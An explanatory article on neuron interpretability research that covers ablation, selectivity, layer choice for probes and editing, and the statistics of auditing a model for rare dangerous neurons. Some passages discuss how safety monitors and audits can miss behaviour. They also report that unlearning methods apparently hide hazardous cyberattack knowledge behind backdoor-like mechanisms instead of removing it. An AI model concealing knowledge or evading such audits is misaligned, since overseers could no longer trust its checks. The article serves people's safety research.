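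During its search for dead neurons, the same study also found neurons that fired only at the first few positions in a text, whatever its topic. It then searched for neurons whose firing depended on position, using 2,048-token passages from Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. It kept neurons for which the mutual information between position and firing was above 0.05, meaning that knowing the position helped to predict whether the neuron fired. An analysis based only on topics would classify such a neuron as an arbitrary mixture, even though its firing follows a simple rule.

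The study also found that each layer had neurons mostly for words and short phrases that earlier layers did not cover. Auditing one layer for a list of dangerous words would therefore miss many neurons in other layers that respond to those words.

### A neuron's output keeps its meaning

These trends concern what activates a neuron. The meaning of a neuron's output appears to change much less with depth. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, if a neuron in layer 12 makes "John" more likely, one can add its fixed output vector to the residual stream at layer 20 instead and check whether "John" still becomes more likely.

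The result makes sense because the layers share one residual stream. A vector written at layer 12 is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. AlexNet has no residual stream, and each layer replaces the output of the one before, so there is no reason to expect the tenth unit of conv4 to be related to the tenth unit of conv5.

This result was not guaranteed, because earlier work had suggested that a model's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, and later layers could have learned to read the same vector differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens, which is less faithful in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version includes a correction for this. If a vector seems to mean something different in an early layer, the lens may be inaccurate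 there. Moving the outputs is a useful check because it changes what the model does as well as what the lens displays.

If this finding holds in other models, "the concept appears in layer 12" is an incomplete description. A neuron in layer 12 writes the concept, but the concept may remain available to every later layer.

### Choosing a layer to monitor

A monitor is usually a probe, which doesn't need any single neuron to represent the concept. As with the rotated AlexNet, a layer can have few neurons that can be labelled and still hold all the information a probe needs, so a low count is a poor reason to rule the layer out for monitoring.

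*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports this for the unrotated AlexNet. It compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and found that the components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. It attributes this to AlexNet's representations being distributed over many neurons.

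Probing a language model requires choosing a token position as well as a layer, because information also has a position in the text. A model may first represent a request as dangerous at the token that names a chemical, then move that information to other positions through attention. A probe in the right layer can therefore miss it by reading the wrong token. It is sensible to train probes at several layers and positions and compare their errors on held-out examples, including rare ones. Neuron counts might help researchers decide where to start.

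Single neurons can be useful as detectors when no labelled examples exist. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is evidence for choosing particular neurons after inspecting them, not for choosing a layer because many of its neurons have a certain label.

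### Choosing a layer to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether the layer where a language model seems to hold a fact is also the best layer in which to change it.

To locate a fact they used causal tracing. GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The method then runs the noisy prompt again, but restores the original MLP outputs at one token over a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those outputs carried information about the fact. The effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

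effect = (*p* restored − *p* noisy) / (*p* original − *p* noisy)

If the probability recovered to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time, and for each layer they took the largest effect at any token.

They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as saying that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. They did this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, at nine layers.

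Edits at layer 6 did not work better for facts that tracing had found near that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little failure for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the contrast between the last layer and the rest. It is not evidence that the choice between layers 5 and 13 matters much.

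The further experiments largely answer this objection. Hase and colleagues used three other editing procedures and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit was designed to resemble it, by forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

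They suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. Information builds up gradually across a model's layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what others contribute. On this view, tracing can correctly show where information travels in the unedited model without indicating where an edit would have the desired effect.

The experiments covered short factual statements in English and two models that are small by current standards. They also worked with whole layers, so they don't show whether editing well-chosen neurons would succeed. Shone and Dunlap later found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Neuron labels may therefore help explain how a model recalls a fact, even when editing any single neuron or layer would not remove the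 fact.

A successful edit may also leave the original knowledge in place. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled a backdoor. Hase and colleagues' measure of success would not detect this, because it uses only the model's answers to a set of prompts. An edit meant to make a model safe to release has to withstand attempts to recover the knowledge, such as unusual prompts or a little further training, whichever layer the engineers chose.

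## What switching neurons off shows

A neuron can have an accurate label and still make no difference to the network's answers. Suppose a neuron responds to every photograph of a bed, but the next layer gives its output a weight of zero. A count of concept detectors would include this neuron, but removing it would not change how the network classifies any photograph. In their paper on falsifiable interpretability, Leavitt and Morcos warn that pictures of what activates a neuron encourage people to assume that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the network's behaviour.

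Researchers can test that assumption with ablation, which means fixing the neuron's activation at one value for every input and measuring how much worse the network does. In single ablation, they switch off one neuron at a time and restore it before moving to the next, which gives a damage score for each neuron. In cumulative ablation, they switch off neurons one after another without restoring them, which gives a curve of the network's accuracy that starts at its normal level and ends at the level of guessing.

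### Zero or the mean

The obvious way to switch a neuron off is to set its activation to zero, since it then adds nothing to the next layer. The usual alternative is to set it to its mean over a dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. Setting it to zero gives the later layers inputs that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to 5 removes only the information about how the activation varies between inputs.

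Contrary to this reasoning, Morcos and colleagues found that cumulative ablation to the mean did significantly more damage than ablation to zero in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A likely reason is that many units in such networks output 0 on most images. If a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1. Ablating it to zero changes its output only on that tenth, while ablating it to the mean changes its output on every image, by 9 where it was active and by 1 everywhere else. An error of 1 from one unit hardly matters, but with hundreds of units ablated, the next layer receives hundreds of these errors on every image.

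In this example, replacing the neuron's activation with its mean still changes it less than replacing it with zero by the usual measure, the average squared change. That change is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9 for the mean and 0.1 × 10² = 10 for zero. So the value that changes the activations less can change the model's answers more. Neither value is right for every neuron, so a damage score means little unless we know which one the researchers used.

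The choice of replacement value also affects scores that are measured relative to ablation. Bushnaq (2024), in the LessWrong thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that many people outside interpretability research don't realise how much a language model's performance drops when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its real activations. A commenter, leogao, agreed and added that measuring the share of lost performance recovered relative to zero ablation gives misleadingly high scores. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 2.5 with the reconstruction in place. If zero ablation raises the loss to 10, the reconstruction has recovered 7.5 of the 8 points lost, or 94%. If a milder ablation raises it only to 3.0, the same reconstruction has recovered 50%. Tigges and colleagues' 73% recovery for simulated neurons is also a share of the damage from ablation, so it could change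 with the replacement value.

Equal rises in loss don't mean equal harm either. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the lower losses take far more computing power to reach.

### Selectivity and damage

If a network relies most on its class-selective units, removing the most selective ones should do the most harm. Morcos and colleagues tested this in a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, switched the unit off and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. Then they compared the units' ranking by selectivity with their ranking by loss increase, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

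On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the ranks. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues used mutual information instead of the index.

The CIFAR-10 figure pools units from every layer, which probably exaggerates the effect. Removing units in early layers did more damage, and selectivity rises with depth, so pooling would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if the two were unrelated within each layer. But when Morcos and colleagues looked at layers separately, they still found a negative relationship in the early ones. They found no relationship in the later layers, where one might most expect selective units to matter.

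They concluded that highly selective units may harm performance, and that studying a network through them may be misleading. They limited this conclusion to selectivity for classes. A unit that responds to wheels helps identify cars, lorries and bicycles, so it can have a clear meaning but a low score on their index of class selectivity.

### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, three of whom helped create *Network Dissection*, soon replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They switched off units in much the same way but also measured accuracy for each class separately. In one of their networks, an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, unit 115 in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels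 and by 15 on bedrooms.

Each class has 200 test images, so overall accuracy is the plain average of 365 class accuracies. A fall of 23 points in one class therefore lowers the average by

23 / 365 ≈ 0.06 percentage points

The bedrooms lower it by another 0.04. These two classes account for about half of the total fall, and the rest is the net of small losses and gains in other classes. The network now misclassifies 46 more youth hostels, out of 73,000 test photographs.

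Many other units behave like this. Removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the units in the same layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

The worst result among 365 classes will be bad, even if only by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues used the random rotation that Bau and colleagues had used to test whether units are special. They rotated the layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated it back, which removes a random mixture of units. Both tests took the worst result among 365 classes, but removing real units hurt the worst-affected class more than removing random mixtures did.

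Zhou and colleagues also found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt performance on the worst-affected class. To test whether that class could be predicted from a unit's label, they trained a simple classifier on units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. Given each unit's overlap scores from *Network Dissection*, the classifier named the right class 38.7% of the time, against 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Given the unit's selectivity for each class, it was right 38.1% of the time, a difference of three units out of the 512 such units in the two test networks. Labels therefore carry information about what a unit does for the network, but no more than selectivity does, and most of the predictions were wrong.

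The two papers' measurements are compatible. Zhou and colleagues agree that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy and that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the size of that effect. But their results undermine the suggestion that studying selective units is misleading, because a unit that matters little on average can be very important for recognizing a particular class, such as youth hostels.

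Averages are a problem for safety work because they weight each behaviour by how often it occurs. If a neuron is essential to something a model does on one prompt in 10,000, losing that behaviour changes the model's overall score by at most 0.01 points. Zhou and colleagues could detect the bed unit's effect only because their dataset already had a separate class for youth hostels. If the dataset had merged youth hostels with 49 equally common kinds of scene that do not involve beds, the 23-point fall would have appeared as less than half a point. A rare and harmful behaviour usually has no class of its own until somebody thinks of it and collects examples.

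### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit, since another network might have recognised bedrooms equally well without a bed unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore intervened during training.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity, known as a regulariser:

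loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

They averaged the class selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the final layer, which has to be selective in order to name a class. With a negative α, training penalises selectivity, and with a positive α it rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting, using two architectures on CIFAR-10 and one on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Penalising selectivity had these effects:

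| Network | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18, stronger penalty | 0.35 → 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, stronger penalty | Divided by about 20 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16-like network on CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16-like network, stronger penalty | Divided by 10 | About 1% lower |

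Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. ResNet18 lost accuracy even at the smallest setting, and fell to about 25% at α = 5.

The penalty might have moved selectivity from individual units into combinations of units, as in a rotated layer. Leavitt and Morcos checked by finding the most selective combination of units in each layer. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not simply moved selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum stayed about the same, so combinations there may still have been selective.

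The network can also lower the index by adding a constant to a unit's activations, which the next layer can subtract without losing anything. For example, a unit that averages 1.0 on its best class and 0.1 on the others scores 0.82. Adding 1.0 to all its activations raises the averages to 2.0 and 1.1 and lowers the score to 0.29. Such shifts could account for part of the fall in the index, but two of Leavitt and Morcos's checks suggest that they don't account for all of it. A second measure of selectivity also fell, and the penalised networks differed from ordinary ones on a similarity measure that ignores these shifts.

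These image classifiers evidently don't need much class selectivity to be accurate. That doesn't settle whether they need units with clear meanings, because the penalty affects a unit that responds to wheels much less than one that responds to a single class.

### Why selective units appear at all

It is odd that networks keep learning selective units if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that these units matter most at the very start of training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell back within a few epochs in the first three of the network's four main stages, but stayed high in the last.

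Ranadive and colleagues switched off units in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from switching units off in random order. In the first three stages of the trained networks, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones. In the last stage it did more, as one would expect so close to the output. In the earlier stages, removing selective units generally did more damage during the first epochs than later in training, but still less than removing random units during those same epochs.

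They also applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three stages at different points in training. A strong penalty from the start left the network significantly less accurate. The same penalty had little effect on accuracy if it began even one epoch later. When they removed an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity from the beginning and gained accuracy. Their result differs from this one mostly because of the strength of the penalty. At α = −1, where Leavitt and Morcos saw their best result, Ranadive and colleagues found little effect no matter when the penalty began. The harm appeared at −5 and became severe at −10 and −20.

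Ranadive and colleagues speculate that an untrained network is close to linear, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. Once the network has learned something better, many early selective units remain as leftovers. A count of labelled units in a finished network would include these leftovers alongside units the network still relies on.

Selectivity may matter in ways that average accuracy does not reveal. Ranadive and colleagues cite later experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, in which more selective networks coped better with adversarial attacks (inputs deliberately altered to cause errors), while less selective networks coped better with naturally occurring distortions. A safety reviewer who expects deliberate attacks might therefore prefer the more selective network despite its lower test score.

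### A total that did predict accuracy

Selectivity failed to predict which units mattered, but a measure based on ablation alone predicted something useful about whole networks. Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order and measured the area under the curve of remaining accuracy. Suppose two networks both start at 100% accuracy. After losing a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of their units, one scores 95%, 80%, 50% and 10%, while the other scores 60%, 30%, 15% and 10%. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.70 and 0.40, and the smaller area means that the second network depends more on each of its units.

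Morcos and colleagues also trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can get right only by memorising each example. As neurons were switched off, these networks lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. This held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though the accuracy curves did not always follow the share of labels that were shuffled. They measured accuracy on the training images because nothing learned from shuffled labels can carry over to new images.

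The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule does, so removing a random part of the network is more likely to impair it. Adding random noise to all the units also hurt the memorising networks more, so the effect does not depend on switching off whole units.

Morcos and colleagues also trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between area and test accuracy. They then drew random groups of 48 combinations and picked the one with the largest area from each. It was among the five best in its group 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice, and its test accuracy was on average about one percentage point below the group's best. An engineer could therefore have used the area to choose a good network without setting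 aside labelled images for a test set.

Some of the 192 settings may have trained badly. If a network has barely learned its training images, its ablation curve will start low and it will also do badly on new images, which would raise the correlation without showing much about memorisation. Knowing how well training accuracy alone predicts test accuracy in the same networks would help. A separate experiment partly answers this worry with 200 CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture and true labels. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. But these networks fell into distinct clusters, so much of the relationship may come from a gap between two types of solution.

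The training method can also change the curve. Dropout can lead a network to keep extra copies of the same information, which protect it against the random loss of units. In Morcos and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until ablation had removed about the share of units that dropout used to remove. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the memorising networks, a difference that a test stopped earlier would have missed. Batch normalisation also made networks more resistant to ablation, so if one of two networks has a larger area under its curve, the reason may be how it was trained.

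Morcos and colleagues considered the method unproven on more complicated datasets and on test images that differ in kind from the training images. Safety questions often concern inputs that differ from the training data in this way. The area also describes average performance on ordinary images, so two networks with the same area could differ completely on images of youth hostels, or in whether a hidden trigger changes their answers.

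The calculation uses no labels for the units, so its success does not support totals that depend on labels. Morcos and colleagues were sceptical of Bau and colleagues' finding that networks with more concept detectors did better on a new task. If a fixed share of units becomes selective, a larger network will have more detectors, and its size might explain why it does better.

### Redundancy and self-repair

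When ablation does little damage, the network may not use the neuron, or it may have another way to do the same job. Suppose neurons A and B both detect beds, and the network needs only one of them to recognise a bedroom. Removing either one alone does no harm, so single ablation gives both a score of zero. Removing both destroys the network's ability to recognise bedrooms. Testing all pairs would reveal this, but a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs.

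Adding up damage scores can also overstate what a group of neurons contributes. If recognising a bedroom requires both neurons A and B, removing either one causes the full loss, so their scores add up to 200% of the ability. The sum is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of a behaviour the group accounts for.

Leavitt and Morcos think redundancy may explain conflicting results about selective units. They cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, which confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted the damage from removing that unit alone, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when the study removed many units.

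Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of units. For each kind of scene, they repeatedly removed whichever unit would reduce accuracy on that scene the most. Removing the first five units lowered accuracy by an average of about 28 percentage points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. So accuracy on a given kind of scene generally depended on a small group of units, even when no single one was essential.

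Training can make this redundancy much greater. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the units in the last convolutional layer during training, no unit in that layer was nearly as important to any class as before. *Network Dissection* also found far fewer interpretable units there, but individual units in the preceding layer became more important. An auditor who tested only the last convolutional layer might have concluded that the network had no specialised units.

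Self-repair differs from redundancy because the replacement becomes active only after the ablation. In a language model, one neuron's output can keep a later neuron switched off. Removing the first neuron then allows the later one to activate and supply some of what is missing. The measured damage is the net effect of losing the first neuron and activating the later one.

Some repair can happen without any backup neuron. Language models usually rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which keeps its overall size about the same. Suppose the stream has a component of 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in an unrelated direction. Its length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so after rescaling to length 1 the answer's component is 0.60. If we remove neurons that supplied half of the 6, the length drops to √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.5, and the answer's component after rescaling is about 0.35. It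 would be 0.30 if we still divided by 10, so rescaling makes up for about a sixth of the loss.

Researchers can separate a neuron's direct effect from the reactions of later components by switching the neuron off while holding all later neurons, attention outputs and scaling factors at their values from the original run. If the answer gets much worse with those values held fixed but hardly changes in an ordinary ablation, later components were compensating. This method doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because a redundant neuron that was already active stays active in both runs.

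### Facts in language models

Early ablation results for language networks were mixed. According to Leavitt and Morcos, a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Also in 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a text is positive or negative, and got ambiguous results.

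Later work on how models recall facts suggests why switching off one neuron so often makes little difference. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how language models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several independent mechanisms that each add some support for possible answers. The mechanisms all support the correct answer, so their sum favours it even if no single mechanism is decisive.

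In a hypothetical model, four mechanisms each add 2 to the score for "Italy", giving it 8, while its only rival, "Greece", has 5. The three-point lead gives "Italy" a probability of about 95%. Removing one mechanism cuts the lead to one point and the probability to 73%, but the model still answers correctly. Removing a second puts "Greece" ahead and leaves "Italy" with 27%. A test that records only right and wrong answers would show no effect from the first removal. Measuring probabilities would show the drop, which is a good reason to record them in ablation experiments.

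In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to get from a name to a fact about it. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these sets often skipped layers, and the models had several sets that worked equally well for the same fact. An engineer who disabled one set could therefore find that the model still retrieved the fact, and wrongly conclude that the set had nothing to do with it.

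Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Several routes to the same fact would also explain this. Because the neurons generally represented related concepts, Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model recalls facts through several interpretable paths, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

This is better evidence for neuron labels than a count of them, because it connects the labels to what happens when the neurons change. It still needs a comparison, because in a prompt about the Colosseum, many active neurons probably relate to Rome, buildings or tourism whether or not the answer depends on them. The labels would be a useful guide to causation if the neurons that affect the answer were more closely related to the fact than equally active neurons that don't.

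Even with accurate labels, removing one fact this way could impair others. A neuron that represents Italy presumably helps with many questions about Italy. Switching off enough of these neurons to stop the model from correctly saying where the Colosseum is might also worsen its answers about Italian food or football. An engineer removing a hazardous fact would need to test the model on related harmless questions, and also on reworded requests for the fact, which might still elicit it through other neurons.

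Some behaviours are easier to control through neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". They also found small sets of neurons that carry individual steps in a chain of reasoning. The agreement result doesn't show that the model needs those 100 neurons. It might still get the grammar right with all of them switched off, because other neurons might carry the same information.

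## What a high percentage leaves out

Ten neurons are 0.001% of a model with a million, so being wrong about all ten would not visibly change any percentage discussed so far. Yet removing the bed unit alone changed how a network classified youth hostels, and a dangerous behaviour might depend on just as few neurons. A high percentage of readable neurons also does not show how many neurons are active at once, whether their labels stay accurate on unusual text, or how they combine.

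### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons are practical to study partly because a model needs so few of them at a time. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer, set the rest to zero and measured the rise in loss. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the strongest 320 and zeroing the other 92.2% raised the loss by 2.9%.

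Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on how it is spread across tokens. Loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the loss started at 2.0, it rose by 0.058. If that rise is spread evenly, each correct token becomes about 6% less likely. But if 1% of the tokens account for the whole rise, the loss on each of them rises by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely.

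Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where a neuron's gate and second number are both negative. These activations are usually weak, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so pruning by strength tends to remove them. If the model needed them back to reason properly, pruning harmed its reasoning more than the average loss shows.

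The 23-model study by inneratom-ai reversed the procedure. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no router and run every neuron on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher:

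| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The last column, which compares only the smallest and largest model in each family, shows that the families differ even after allowing for their different size ranges. The number did not fall in any family.

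In an audit, the percentage is the share of the model a reviewer can ignore on a given token, but the remaining work depends on the number of neurons left. Suppose a reviewer spends ten seconds on the label of each neuron that the model needs for one token. That takes about 39 hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 794 hours, or 20 working weeks, for the largest. A program could read the labels much faster, and many of the same neurons would recur on the next token, but the larger model would still require more work. The work of writing the labels depends on the total number of neurons, which grows from about 37,000 in the smallest model to 1.3 million in the largest.

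These counts may overstate how many neurons carry essential information. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and the model's predictions were poor at first. They then trained a linear map, a single table of weights, to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those obtained with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLP blocks. So the strong neurons can supply much of what the weak ones contributed. But the correction has no labels, so a reviewer who relied on it would also have to trust or explain it.

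### The shared expert and the router

The 92.2% figure excludes the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token regardless of routing and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. According to inneratom-ai, counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under the pruning rule from 7.8% to about 18%. These numbers imply that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer, so the model keeps about 820 of 4,600 active neurons in each layer.

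That 18% is based on the assumption that every neuron in the shared expert is necessary, so it overestimates what the model needs. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The 12% figure is still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, so the criticism changes the size of Tigges and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it.

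Routing affects whether the result applies to dense models. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used probes limited to a few neurons and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models. The gap widened as routers used a smaller part of the model for each token. This supports Tigges and colleagues' choice of model for finding readable neurons, but their numbers may overstate how readable a dense model's neurons are.

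The router may also partly explain why the neurons look selective, as inneratom-ai found in two other models, and no neuron label describes the router. A neuron might be labeled "Python code" only because the router sends mostly Python to its expert. If a strange prompt led the router to send poetry there, the neuron would fire on poetry too.

### Finding ten neurons among 442,368

A random sample can estimate a percentage well but is likely to miss something rare. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 12,288 MLP neurons, or 442,368 in total. Cammarata estimated that about 2–4% of poles in a larger model from the same family are not yet understood. If 3% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B are not understood, that is 13,271 neurons.

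Suppose that ten of the model's neurons matter for some dangerous behaviour, and an auditor examines 1,000 neurons chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − 10/442,368)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.2%

The same sample would give a quite accurate estimate of the share of neurons that are not understood, at 3% give or take one percentage point. So the auditor could report an accurate percentage and still have a 98% chance of having missed every neuron that matters.

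Finding no dangerous neurons in the sample of 1,000 is weak reassurance. If a fraction *q* of all neurons were dangerous, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%, or roughly 1,300 neurons in this model, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than that are dangerous.

The auditor would have to examine about 114,500 neurons, more than a quarter of the model's total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. For the same chance of including all ten, the sample would have to contain 99.5% of the model's neurons.

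### When every neuron has a label

A full census removes the sampling problem, and models of this size are small enough for one. The website *Neuron Persona Library* presents a census of Qwen3-8B. For each neuron, the researchers added its fixed vector to the residual stream in one run and subtracted it in another, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when they added the vector for neuron 271 in layer 7.

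That answer does not show that neuron 271 is a smallpox neuron, let alone a dangerous one. The added vector started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, and the researchers reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. Ordinary text might never activate the neuron nearly that strongly. The census also used only one question.

Its labels also contain errors. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, categorised the replies, and no human checked its work. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the computer merely processed them in different batches. The makers reran 580 clear cases in which the model had claimed another identity, and 536 gave the same result. If all 34,220 such replies were equally reliable, about 2,600 would not reproduce, and less clear cases may well reproduce less often.

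A census of neurons has no sampling error, but it can still have labelling errors. Suppose a tool checks all 442,368 neurons for relevance to the dangerous behaviour, catching 95% of the relevant neurons and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the ten relevant neurons and about 4,420 irrelevant ones, so about one flagged neuron in 470 is relevant. Checking the flagged neurons again with a second tool that has the same error rates would leave about nine relevant neurons and 44 false alarms, as long as the two tools' errors were independent.

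The chance that the tool misses all ten neurons depends on whether its errors are independent from one neuron to the next. If they are, the chance is about one in ten trillion. But independence is a strong assumption, because the ten neurons may share a property that makes the tool miss them. For example, they may all predict the next word, while the tool uses only the words before. In the extreme case where the tool either catches all ten or misses all ten, the chance of missing them is 5%. Running the same tool again would not help, so a second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as what the neurons add to the output instead of what activates them.

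### Text outside the sample

Even a census of every neuron tests only some of the possible inputs. testingthewaters argues for testing other texts because the original purpose of this research was to explain unexpected harmful behaviour, and perhaps to predict it in models that do not exist yet. Descriptions of neurons are based on text that researchers already have, so predicting activations well on similar text is only weak evidence that the descriptions will work on a prompt unlike anything in the sample. The BERT neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, whose apparent meaning changed from one collection of text to the next, gives some reason for concern.

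testingthewaters suggests a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Labels can easily fail this. On a recipe for lemon cake, a list of active neurons for lemons, baking and sugar would add little to what the reader already knows.

One proposed test is a randomly generated puzzle with a hidden state. The model sees a series of observations and has to predict the next one. Because the puzzle is new, the model has to work out its rules from the prompt, and a label based on web text may not describe what a neuron does in the process. Another test would use system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and the documents that developers train a model to follow. testingthewaters groups these as texts that may have received special emphasis in training, so a model might process them differently from other text.

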